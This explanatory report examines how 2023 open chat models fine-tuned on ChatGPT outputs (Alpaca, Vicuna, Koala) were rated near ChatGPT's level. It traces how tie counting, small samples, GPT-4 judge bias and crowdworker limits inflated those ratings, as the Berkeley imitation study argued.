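# Crowd ratings that overestimated open chat models imitating ChatGPT

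## How open models came to be trained on ChatGPT's answers, and how answers are rated

In the spring of 2023, several university groups released free chat models trained on answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched the previous November, or from a close relative of it. The training cost a few hundred dollars. Early comparisons, some by people and some by another language model, rated the new models close to the systems they imitated. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley disputed what such ratings showed. They built similar models that also got high ratings from people, but found little or no improvement on tests of knowledge and programming. They concluded that the models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers (their length, layout, word choice and tone) and that raters had mistaken this style for quality.

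Whether that explanation holds depends on what this sort of training can change in a model, and on what each way of rating measures.

### Base models and fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it is not yet an assistant. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as a random web page might.

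Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. For an assistant, these are requests paired with good answers. OpenAI paid people to write such answers and to rank the model's answers. The fine-tuned model, InstructGPT, answered the Moon request with one plain sentence about people who went there, took pictures and sent them back.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the procedure as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, rather than teaching it much that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. So more than a year before the first ChatGPT imitators, OpenAI had shown that people can prefer a small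 model that answers in the right manner to a far larger one. That preference is partly deserved, because doing what the user asked is a real merit and not a surface feature. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning on customers' requests could make a model worse at some academic tests, an effect it called an alignment tax.

### Where the examples came from

A university group that wanted its own assistant lacked a strong base model and a good set of examples. Meta provided the base model in February 2023, when it released four to researchers. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes these models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters and were trained on 1.0 to 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics processor.

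The examples came from existing assistants. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written, and used them to prompt text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the same generation as ChatGPT, to produce more. They reported that the resulting 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

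Within weeks, even the $500 proved avoidable. ChatGPT's users were posting their conversations on a public website, ShareGPT, where anyone could collect them. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 of these conversations for around $300. Training took one day on eight processors, or roughly 200 processor-hours, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). Meta had used 135,000 processor-hours to train the base model. This difference explains why people were excited and why doubts followed. If the method worked, a few hundred dollars bought most of what OpenAI had built. But if a model's ability comes mainly from its original training, another 200 processor-hours could hardly have added much.

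The Stanford group restricted its model to academic research because OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use.

### Imitation, distillation and the missing probabilities

An imitation model is an open model fine-tuned on a proprietary assistant's answers. The procedure resembles an older one, distillation, and people often use that word for both. They differ in how much information from the teacher model is available to train the student model.

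*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes distillation as training a small network to match the probabilities that a large network assigns to every possible answer. An image classifier shown a BMW may assign nearly all the probability to "BMW", but it still assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities carry information about how the large network generalises. On a test with handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, although its only information about threes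 came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to images of other digits.

For a language model the difference fits in two lines. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability that the next token is v, and q(v) for the student's. At each position in the text, distillation in its simplest form minimises

−Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

while imitation minimises

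−log q(y), where y is the single token that the teacher happened to produce.

ChatGPT's users could see its answers (y) but not its probabilities (p), architecture or training data. Because each answer is drawn from p, an enormous number of answers would eventually convey the same information as the probabilities. A model could therefore in principle learn the same things by imitation, but it would need many more examples because each answer carries less information than the probabilities do.

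The number of answers needed depends on how much of the assistant one wants to copy. Broad imitation uses varied conversations to copy the assistant across all tasks, while targeted imitation uses its answers to only one kind of task. Gudibande and colleagues tried both. For broad imitation, they combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT with about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. For targeted imitation, they gave ChatGPT five short factual questions with answers, asked for more like them, and repeated this until they had 6,000. A targeted model is tested on the kind of question it was trained on, whereas a broad one must handle requests unlike any in its training data. Success at targeted imitation is therefore weak evidence that broad imitation works.

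### Three ways of judging a chat model

In a blind pairwise comparison, a rater sees one prompt and two answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. The Berkeley raters were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Pairwise comparison suits requests that have no answer key, such as a letter or a travel plan. Its weakness is that raters see style and content together, and they can notice a false statement in a fluent answer only if they already know the subject or take the time to look it up.

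A model judge is a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, that rates answers in place of a person. LMSYS put a question and two models' answers into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score each answer out of ten, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. This is quick and cheap, but LMSYS called the method "not yet a rigorous approach" and found GPT-4 poor at judging programming and mathematics, where a confident wrong answer is easy to write. Agreement between a model judge and human raters is also weak evidence that their ratings are accurate, since the same features of an answer may sway both.

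A targeted test is a benchmark of one ability with checkable answers. Four of them recur in the cases:

- Natural Questions, from Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, consists of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Sample: what colour was John Wilkes Booth's hair? (Jet-black.)
- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Sample: how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? (76.)
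- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 programming problems, and a solution counts only if it runs and passes a set of automatic checks. Sample: write a function that adds 1 to every element of a list.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps. Sample: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally; how many does each get? (Six.)

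Hendrycks and colleagues also tested people on MMLU. Mechanical Turk workers without special training scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing and an estimated 90% or so for experts. Comparing two chat answers is easier than taking a law exam, but the workers' low score suggests that raters from Mechanical Turk could miss many errors in specialised answers.

To test a base model, the tester places a few solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. Touvron and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B answered 20.1% of Natural Questions correctly with no examples, 28.1% with five and 31.9% with 64. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested under the same conditions.

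The tests also differ in how much the style of an answer affects the score. On MMLU, the tester takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, without needing to read any prose. When testers use Natural Questions on language models, they withhold the Wikipedia page and require an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that puts "jet-black" in a friendly sentence can lose the point. A model that learns to give chatty answers could therefore score lower without losing any knowledge.

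### What a tie does to the score

Reports of pairwise comparisons often give an equal-or-better rate, which is the share of prompts on which raters preferred a model's answer to its rival's or called a tie. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna's rate against ChatGPT was 45%. Because a tie counts in favour of both models, a rate of 50% means parity only if there are no ties.

Suppose two models are equally good and raters call a tie on a share t of the prompts. The models split the remaining 1 − t evenly, so each wins (1 − t)/2, and each has an equal-or-better rate of

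(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

With ties on 40% of prompts, both models score 70% against each other. A rater who clicked at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would give each model 67% on average.

The rate is in fact just one minus the share of losses. A model at 70% has lost on 30% of the prompts, and the figure leaves open how the other 70% divide into wins and ties:

| Ties | Wins | Losses | Position against the rival |
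|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | well ahead |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | level |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | well behind |

The Berkeley group's headline figure for its imitation models was about 70%, so what its raters found depends partly on how many of the ratings were ties. A tie is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the two answers are equally good or that the rater could not tell which was better.

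### Timeline

- 13 March 2023: Taori and colleagues release Alpaca.
- 30 March 2023: LMSYS releases Vicuna.
- April 2023: a Berkeley group releases Koala, another LLaMA fine-tuned largely on ChatGPT conversations. Its makers go on to write the Berkeley study.
- 24 April 2023: start of the voting period for Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, in LMSYS's June ranking.
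- 25 May 2023: Gudibande and colleagues post the first version of the Berkeley study, with results on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval.
- 22 June 2023: LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranks models by 42,000 human votes, by GPT-4's grades and by MMLU, side by side.
- 2024: Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) publish the revised study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, with GSM8K among the tests.

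## Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala: the first claims of near parity

Between 13 March and 3 April 2023, three university teams released imitation models built on LLaMA. Each team compared its model with an OpenAI system and found the two close, but each used a different kind of judge.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-13B |
| Training data | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 | about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations | ShareGPT conversations, other ChatGPT answers, open datasets |
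| Cost | under $600 | about $300 | under $100 |
| Judges | five student authors | GPT-4 | about 100 crowdworkers |
| Prompts | test set of the self-instruct method | 80 questions written by GPT-4 | two sets of 180 |
| OpenAI rival | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Result | 90 wins to 89 | 92% of ChatGPT's points | at least tied in over half of cases |

None of the teams reported scores on targeted tests when they announced their models, so their claims of parity rest only on these comparisons.

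### Alpaca: 90 wins to 89

Taori and colleagues tested Alpaca on prompts from self-instruct, the project whose method they had adapted to generate their training examples. The prompts covered tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers blind with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, and the team wrote that the two models performed very similarly.

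A result this close looks like a precise finding of equality, but the sample is small. With 179 decided comparisons, the standard error of the winning share is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 179) ≈ 3.7 percentage points,

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 7.3 points. Alpaca's share of 50.3% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 58%. At the bottom of that range, text-davinci-003 would win four comparisons for every three that Alpaca won. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would have taken more than 1,000 decided comparisons.

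The choice of prompts also made a close result more likely. Alpaca was trained on instructions generated with the self-instruct method, so the test resembled its training data. LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, objected that the best chatbots could answer these prompts so well that people had trouble telling them apart. If that is right, the result was close partly because the prompts were easy.

Two months later, the Stanford team ran a larger comparison for *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). They gave Alpaca and several other models 805 instructions, including 252 from the self-instruct test set and others from the Vicuna and Koala evaluations. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test chose between each model's answer and one from text-davinci-003. They could not call a tie, so 50% means parity. They preferred Alpaca 40.7% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points,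 which puts it clearly behind, and the untuned LLaMA-7B only 6.5% of the time. Fine-tuning had greatly improved people's opinion of the answers, but the tie reported in March did not hold up on a broader set of prompts with judges from outside the team.

Most of that gain required only 10,000 of the 52,000 examples. When Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on that many, the crowdworkers preferred its answers 44.3% of the time, and adding the other 42,000 brought no visible improvement.

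Taori and colleagues also did not compare Alpaca with ChatGPT. They compared it with text-davinci-003, which gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, and Alpaca had learned to answer briefly too. The gap between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT depends on the test conditions. When Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, crowdworkers preferred it to text-davinci-003 only 52.9% of the time. Without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons in a similar test with language models as judges. ChatGPT's longer answers may explain some of that lead, since both the crowdworkers and the model judges favoured length. Still, readers could infer little from Alpaca's draw with text-davinci-003 about how it would do against ChatGPT in ordinary use.

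Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity, and reported that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. In one of their examples, Alpaca answered that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which was the capital until 1974.

### Vicuna and the meaning of "90%"

LMSYS wanted harder questions and a cheaper judge, and it used GPT-4 for both purposes. GPT-4 generated questions in eight categories, including role play, programming and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up). The team picked ten per category. GPT-4 then scored Vicuna's answer to each question beside a rival's, which gave these totals over the 80 questions:

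| Rival | Rival's points | Vicuna's points | Rival's points as a share of Vicuna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (untuned) | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 101% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 109% |

LMSYS's famous claim that Vicuna had "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row, where Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement also reported that GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions, which is a share of questions won, not a ratio of points.

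A ratio of scores measures relative ability only if zero points correspond to zero ability. As the first row shows, GPT-4 gave even the untuned LLaMA-13B, which often fails to follow an instruction at all, an average of 6.4 points out of ten, or 74% of Vicuna's points. "90% of the quality" therefore does not mean nine tenths of the ability.

A fairer measure is the share of the gap closed, which is the imitation model's gain over its base model divided by ChatGPT's lead over that base model. LMSYS never had GPT-4 compare LLaMA directly with ChatGPT, but multiplying LLaMA's score relative to Vicuna by Vicuna's score relative to ChatGPT (0.74 × 0.92) puts LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT's score. Vicuna then closed (92 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about three quarters, of the gap. This is still impressive, but it only measures a gap in the scores GPT-4 gave, which may not track knowledge or reasoning.

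The scores were also unstable. Vicuna's total on the same 80 questions ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model's answers were shown alongside its own. That 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 was evidently grading each answer partly by comparing it with the other one.

Vicuna looks weaker when questions are counted instead of points. It equaled or beat ChatGPT on 45% of the 80 questions, and ChatGPT won the other 44. In the same announcement, LMSYS described Vicuna's answers as "on par with ChatGPT".

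The order in which GPT-4 saw the two answers probably hurt Vicuna. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 judge the answers to the same 80 questions in both orders. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of them when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second, and swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 questions. According to *Orca* (2023), a paper on another imitation model, the Vicuna set-up put the reference model first, in the position that GPT-4 favoured. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, re-scored the answers and gave Vicuna 91.2% of ChatGPT's points with ChatGPT first and 98.7% with Vicuna first. The average is 94.9%, so correcting for order moves Vicuna closer to parity by this measure.

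The more serious doubt is about GPT-4's reliability as a judge. Three researchers on Wang's team rated the 80 pairs by hand, using the criteria that LMSYS had given GPT-4. With the original prompt, GPT-4 matched their majority verdict (win, tie or loss) 52.7% of the time. The individual researchers matched it 71.7% of the time on average, though each of them had a vote in that majority. GPT-4 was more dependable when the difference was large, preferring Vicuna to Alpaca-13B on 92.5% of questions in either order. So GPT-4's preference for Vicuna over Alpaca was solid, but the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT was roughly the kind of difference that this method could not measure well.

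LMSYS put an asterisk after the 90% figure in the title of its announcement, and in the accompanying note described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The team also warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and might get facts wrong.

### Koala and the first human comparison with ChatGPT

The Berkeley team behind *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) was the only one of the three to ask people from outside the project to compare its model with ChatGPT. The team trained two versions. Koala-Distill learned from about 30,000 ShareGPT conversations and a research collection of questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered. Koala-All added several open datasets, including Alpaca's 52,000 examples and large sets of answers that people had rated as good or bad. The team expected the larger mixture to do better and used Koala-All for its main comparisons.

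About 100 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the answers blind and could call a tie. They judged answers to 180 prompts from Alpaca's evaluation and 180 queries that real users had posted online. The team removed non-English prompts and programming prompts from the second set because crowdworkers could not reliably review the answers. That was reasonable, but it removed the questions on which wrong answers are easiest to expose, since one can run a program and see whether it works.

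Geng and colleagues reported that Koala at least tied with ChatGPT in over half of the cases. How close that is to parity depends on how common ties were, which their comparison with Alpaca helps estimate. On the users' queries, raters preferred Koala to Alpaca in nearly half the cases and rated it equal or better in 70%, so a little over 20% were ties. If ties were as common in the comparison with ChatGPT, two equally good models would each win or tie about 60% of the time, and a rate only slightly above 50% would mean that ChatGPT was ahead.

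The ratings here also depended a good deal on whether the test prompts came from a source similar to the model's training data. Koala and Alpaca came out about level on Alpaca's own test prompts, and Koala did better only on the users' queries. Geng and colleagues pointed out that these queries resembled the conversations in Koala's training data, but argued that they were also closer to what people would ask an assistant in practice.

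Koala-All did slightly worse than Koala-Distill, although the difference may have been due to chance. Geng and colleagues inferred that conversations with ChatGPT were of such high quality that even twice as much other data added little. They also suggested that curating good datasets might do more to make models safer, more factual and more capable than simply making existing systems larger. Their experiment could not support that comparison with size, because they reported results for only one size of model and so had no measurement of what a larger base model would have gained. They also had not measured factual accuracy separately from the raters' general impression.

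In the same post, Geng and colleagues warned that Koala sometimes made up facts in a very confident tone, which they thought was probably a result of fine-tuning on dialogue. They suggested that smaller models might take on the confident style of larger ones before they became equally factual. They left this possibility for later study and did not apply it to their own ratings. If it was true, it cast doubt on those ratings, because the crowdworkers may have rewarded the confident tone and missed the errors.

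### How the qualifications were lost

Journalists soon reported Alpaca's comparison with text-davinci-003 as a comparison with ChatGPT. The headline of New Atlas' *The genie escapes* said that Stanford had copied ChatGPT for less than $600, and the opening sentence said that Alpaca performed similarly to "the astonishing ChatGPT" on many tasks. Further down, the article gave the score of 90 to 89 and quoted the team's caveat about scale and diversity. The two models were easy to confuse because people used "GPT-3.5" for both text-davinci-003 and the model inside ChatGPT. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) correctly described the comparison as one with GPT-3.5, but its headline named ChatGPT.

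Vicuna's 90% figure also lost its caveats as others repeated it. *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), a press release from MBZUAI, one of the partner universities, called the model a "rival to ChatGPT" in its headline. Sapling's *Koala vs. Vicuna*, a software vendor's comparison page, attributed the 90% to "user preference tests", although the only judge was GPT-4. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more careful and twice called the evaluation "non-scientific".

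The claims had their greatest effect through a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted on an internal system in early April. Colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to a source quoted in *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). It became public on 4 May, when Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. He wrote that outsiders were improving small open models within days, for about $100 each time, and that the best of these models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He also wrote that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was comparable in quality.

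Sernau had noticed some of the weaknesses in the evidence. In his memo's entry on Vicuna, he put "parity" in quotation marks and called the evaluation method "suspect". In the entry on Koala, he acknowledged that ChatGPT still had a slight edge and correctly reported that users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Yet the heading above that entry read "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference Between a 13B Open Model and ChatGPT". The preference figure can't show this, because raters who could tell the two models apart perfectly well, but preferred each about half the time, would produce the same result.

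The memo also reproduced LMSYS's bar chart of the scores GPT-4 gave the models. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, described Sernau's version, which showed LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca at 76% and Vicuna at 92%, with added labels that put Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. The second gap was wrong because Sernau had dated Vicuna to 19 March, eleven days before LMSYS announced it. Both gaps were actually 17 days, so the releases were not accelerating. Anyone who extended the mistaken trend would have expected an open model to overtake ChatGPT within the month.

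The chart obscured the fact that all three bars represent the same base model, LLaMA-13B, first untuned and then fine-tuned on two different datasets. (LMSYS had tested a 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, larger than the one that Taori and colleagues evaluated.) The rise from 68% to 92% thus shows how much a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning could raise GPT-4's rating of one base model. Sernau took it as evidence that open developers were catching up in quality, and advised Google to treat training giant models from scratch as "the hard path".

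Even without parity, open models were cheap to adapt, and hobbyists were running them on laptops and phones, as the memo argued. But its prediction that customers would stop paying depended on parity. When Patel and Ahmad published the memo, they said that they disagreed with it and that other researchers they had asked did too.

Three weeks later, Gudibande and colleagues cited Vicuna's 90% figure and the leaked memo as examples of the belief they were testing. The study's eight authors included all seven members of the Koala team, who had by then given up their April view that better data might matter more than a larger model.

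## The Berkeley study: what the crowdworkers were asked and how they voted

In April 2023, the Koala team had tested one size of model against ChatGPT. For the new study, Gudibande and colleagues trained imitation models from three base models, using varying amounts of ChatGPT's text, and paid crowdworkers to compare their answers with ChatGPT's. The quality of the answers surprised the researchers at first. The imitation models followed instructions, which untuned base models often failed to do, and the crowdworkers rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter version's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

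### Three base models and up to 150 million tokens

The three base models were LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-7B and the smallest, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The group used size as a proxy for base model quality, but noted that better training text or a better design could also improve a model. The two LLaMA models allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes. GPT-2 is older and was trained on different text, so size alone may not explain the gap between it and the LLaMA models.

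The group trained all three on the same broad imitation data. The largest part was the 50,000 ShareGPT conversations left from about 90,000 after the group removed repeated queries and conversations that a language detector marked as non-English. The rest came from HC3, a research dataset with ChatGPT's answers to about 24,000 questions, and from two Discord servers where people could talk to ChatGPT bots.

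To check how varied the queries were, the group matched each query with the most similar other one and scored their overlap in wording with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100%. The average was 8%, compared with 61% for an academic collection of instructions. The group also sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand. Nearly a third were requests to write something, and about a sixth were about programming.

The models made one pass through the training data and learned to predict only ChatGPT's words, not the user's. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest was less than 1/6,000 the size of the text Meta had used to train LLaMA.

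The learning rate schedule may have held back the models trained on little data. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, rose from zero over the first 1,000 steps. Each step covered 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens, so 1,000 steps used about 65 million tokens. If the group used this schedule for every model, a model trained on 20 million tokens stopped after about 300 steps, before the learning rate had reached a third of its peak. That would make additional data look more useful than it was.

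### The prompts

The raters judged answers to 255 prompts. The group had dropped any prompt whose BLEU overlap with a training example exceeded 20%, so that a model could not score well by repeating a memorised answer. It also left out non-English and programming prompts, as the Koala evaluation had. The raters therefore never judged code, so a model could earn a high rating and still do poorly on the targeted programming test that the group ran later.

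The group released a list of test prompts, which Hugging Face's *Koala-test-set* reproduces. The list has 180 entries, so it isn't the exact set of 255, but it gives a good idea of what people were asking chatbots at the time. Many of the requests have no wrong answer, such as one for the first act of a Shakespearean play about a porcupine who wants to be a seamstress. A rater could check others in a minute, such as a request to convert a meeting time from Pacific to Taipei time. An explanation of sarcoidosis for a five-year-old is harder to judge, because a rater who doesn't know the disease can tell whether the answer is simple but not whether it is right.

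A few of the prompts on the Hugging Face list have no proper answer. One user wanted an executive summary of a company's website, which a model without web access would have to make up. Another described a Dungeons & Dragons fight and asked whether a roll of 24 hits, without giving the enemy's armour. A third asked how much Mick received after paying a teacher $800 for 40 lessons. The best response to such a prompt is to point out the problem, but a rater in a hurry may prefer a model that answers anyway.

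### From three votes to one verdict

Gudibande and colleagues collected the ratings on Mechanical Turk as follows:

1. A worker saw a prompt and two answers, one from ChatGPT and one from the model under test. The order was random and the models had no names.
2. The worker picked the answer with the better "overall subjective quality" or marked the two as equal.
3. Two other workers rated the same pair.
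4. The group took the majority verdict on each prompt and averaged the verdicts over all the prompts.

Each model received 765 ratings. The 71 workers earned roughly $15 an hour, and the ratings cost about $5,000 including fees.

These figures put a rough limit on how long a worker spent on each pair. At $15 an hour, $5,000 pays for at most 333 hours. The group's graphs cover the untuned LLaMA-13B, imitation models of three sizes, and several amounts of data. If they cover only six models, the workers gave 4,590 ratings and had a little over four minutes for each. With more models, or after subtracting the fees, they had less. Four minutes is enough to read two answers and perhaps look up one fact, but not to check a page of claims about an unfamiliar subject.

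The group accepted workers from English-speaking countries who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 95% of their work approved. This was a middling filter by the standards that *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) collects from earlier research. One older recommendation was 95% approval and 500 tasks, while more recent research favoured 99% and about 2,500 tasks. Workers object that 99% is unreasonable, because requesters often reject work without explanation and a single rejection hurts a newcomer most. A high approval rate means that earlier requesters accepted someone's work, but that person may still know no medicine or physics.

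The question matters at least as much as who answered it. LMSYS had told GPT-4 to consider accuracy, but the Berkeley workers had to judge overall quality, and each could decide how much a factual error should count. A worker who preferred a clear, friendly answer with a mistake in it to a dull, correct one was following the instructions. A reader would therefore be wrong to take the resulting figure as a measure of knowledge.

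### How close to parity was 70%?

For a rate of 70% on 255 prompts, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 255) ≈ 2.9 percentage points,

which gives a 95% range of about 64% to 76%. A lucky draw of prompts therefore cannot explain the high rating. The formula takes no account of who the raters were, however. If a few of the 71 workers supplied most of the votes, the result could depend heavily on their tastes.

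The 70% figure means the two models were level only if 40% of the verdicts were ties. If there were fewer ties, the imitation model was ahead, and if there were more, ChatGPT was ahead.

Gudibande and colleagues reported only the combined rate of wins and ties in both versions of their paper. In May 2023 they announced that they were releasing the anonymised ratings, which should make it possible to count the ties, but the 2024 version points only to the test prompts.

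Another comparison from the same month shows how misleading the combined rate can be. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, nearly all from human writers. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of Google's Bard 58% of the time and Bard's answer better the other 42%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that people typically preferred Bard, so LIMA must have won fewer than 42% of the comparisons outright, and the rest of its 58% were ties.

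The Berkeley group's majority vote adds a further complication. Three workers with three options can all disagree, and Gudibande and colleagues did not explain how they counted such prompts. If they counted them as ties, the voting procedure could raise the rate by itself. Suppose each worker independently prefers ChatGPT with probability c. At least two of the three then do so with probability

3c²(1 − c) + c³ = c²(3 − 2c),

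and the imitation model gets credit for every other prompt. For two equally good models, this produces the following equal-or-better rates:

| Ties among single ratings | Average of single ratings | Majority vote, three-way splits left out | Majority vote, three-way splits counted as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 56% | 65% |
| 30% | 65% | 64% | 72% |
| 33% (random clicking) | 67% | 67% | 74% |
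| 40% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Real workers agree more often than independent ones would because they see the same two answers. If they agreed perfectly, the majority vote would change nothing, and evenly matched models would need ties in 40% of ratings to reach 70%. If they voted independently and splits counted as ties, 27% would be enough. In the earlier comparison of Koala with Alpaca, a little over 20% of verdicts were ties. If ties were equally rare here, the workers preferred the imitation model to ChatGPT. But ties may well have been more common, because the new models' answers looked so much like ChatGPT's.

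Random clicking would also have produced a figure close to 70%, so that figure alone does not show that the workers were judging the answers. The Berkeley ratings also rose with the size of the base model, which is some evidence of real judgement because random clicks would not produce that pattern. Even so, careless votes would pull every model's rate towards the 67–74% expected from random clicking, which would raise the rate of a model that ChatGPT clearly beats.

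The Berkeley group did not report how often the three workers agreed, but Zhou and colleagues measured agreement among their own crowdworkers. They gave a pair of raters one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of them called a tie, and the workers scored 82%. Random clicking would score 56%, so their workers were clearly responding to the answers, though they still disagreed fairly often.

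The 70% is also higher than the same team's result in April, when Koala tied with or beat ChatGPT in "over half" of cases. The new models were trained on more ShareGPT conversations, the prompts were different, and the method of counting may also have contributed to the rise. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the team's models had improved.

### More conversations or a better base model

Gudibande and colleagues found that ratings soon levelled off as the models were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. If imitation could eventually close the gap with ChatGPT, one would expect ratings to keep rising. The learning-rate schedule should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on the most data, which makes the plateau more convincing.

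With 255 prompts, the ratings rule out a large benefit from more conversations but could have missed a small one. The difference between two rates near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent, and somewhat less if the same prompts are hard for both models, so a real improvement of 5 points might easily go unnoticed.

Raters in other studies also gave models little credit for being trained on more examples. In the Stanford experiment with Alpaca's data, a model trained on 10,000 examples did as well as one trained on 52,000. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on all 52,000, and crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, which used the same base model and 1,000 examples. LIMA's examples were also better chosen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity, but it does show that people can be satisfied with very little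 fine-tuning when the base model is strong.

The size of the base model made a clearer difference in the Berkeley study. The larger it was, the more often raters judged the imitation model's answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. This is hard to explain if raters responded only to copied style, because all three models had the same teacher and the same kind of training data. But a larger model may also copy style more faithfully, and the ratings alone can't distinguish that from better content.

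Crowdworkers could notice when a competing model was stronger. They rated LIMA equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, but 46% against Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and 43% against GPT-4. On everyday requests like these, ChatGPT may have been close enough to the imitation models that many raters saw little difference.

### GPT-4 on the same prompts

Gudibande and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rank each pair of answers, following LMSYS's procedure from the Vicuna evaluation. GPT-4's ratings showed the same two trends: they stayed roughly flat as the amount of imitation data grew, and rose with the size of the base model.

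GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT more than the crowdworkers did. The group called the difference slight, but its graphs suggest a larger one. The scale for the crowdworkers' ratings runs to 80%, while the scales for GPT-4's end at 40% and 50%. The imitation models' rates were therefore probably at least 20 points lower with GPT-4 as judge, near the 45% that Vicuna had received.

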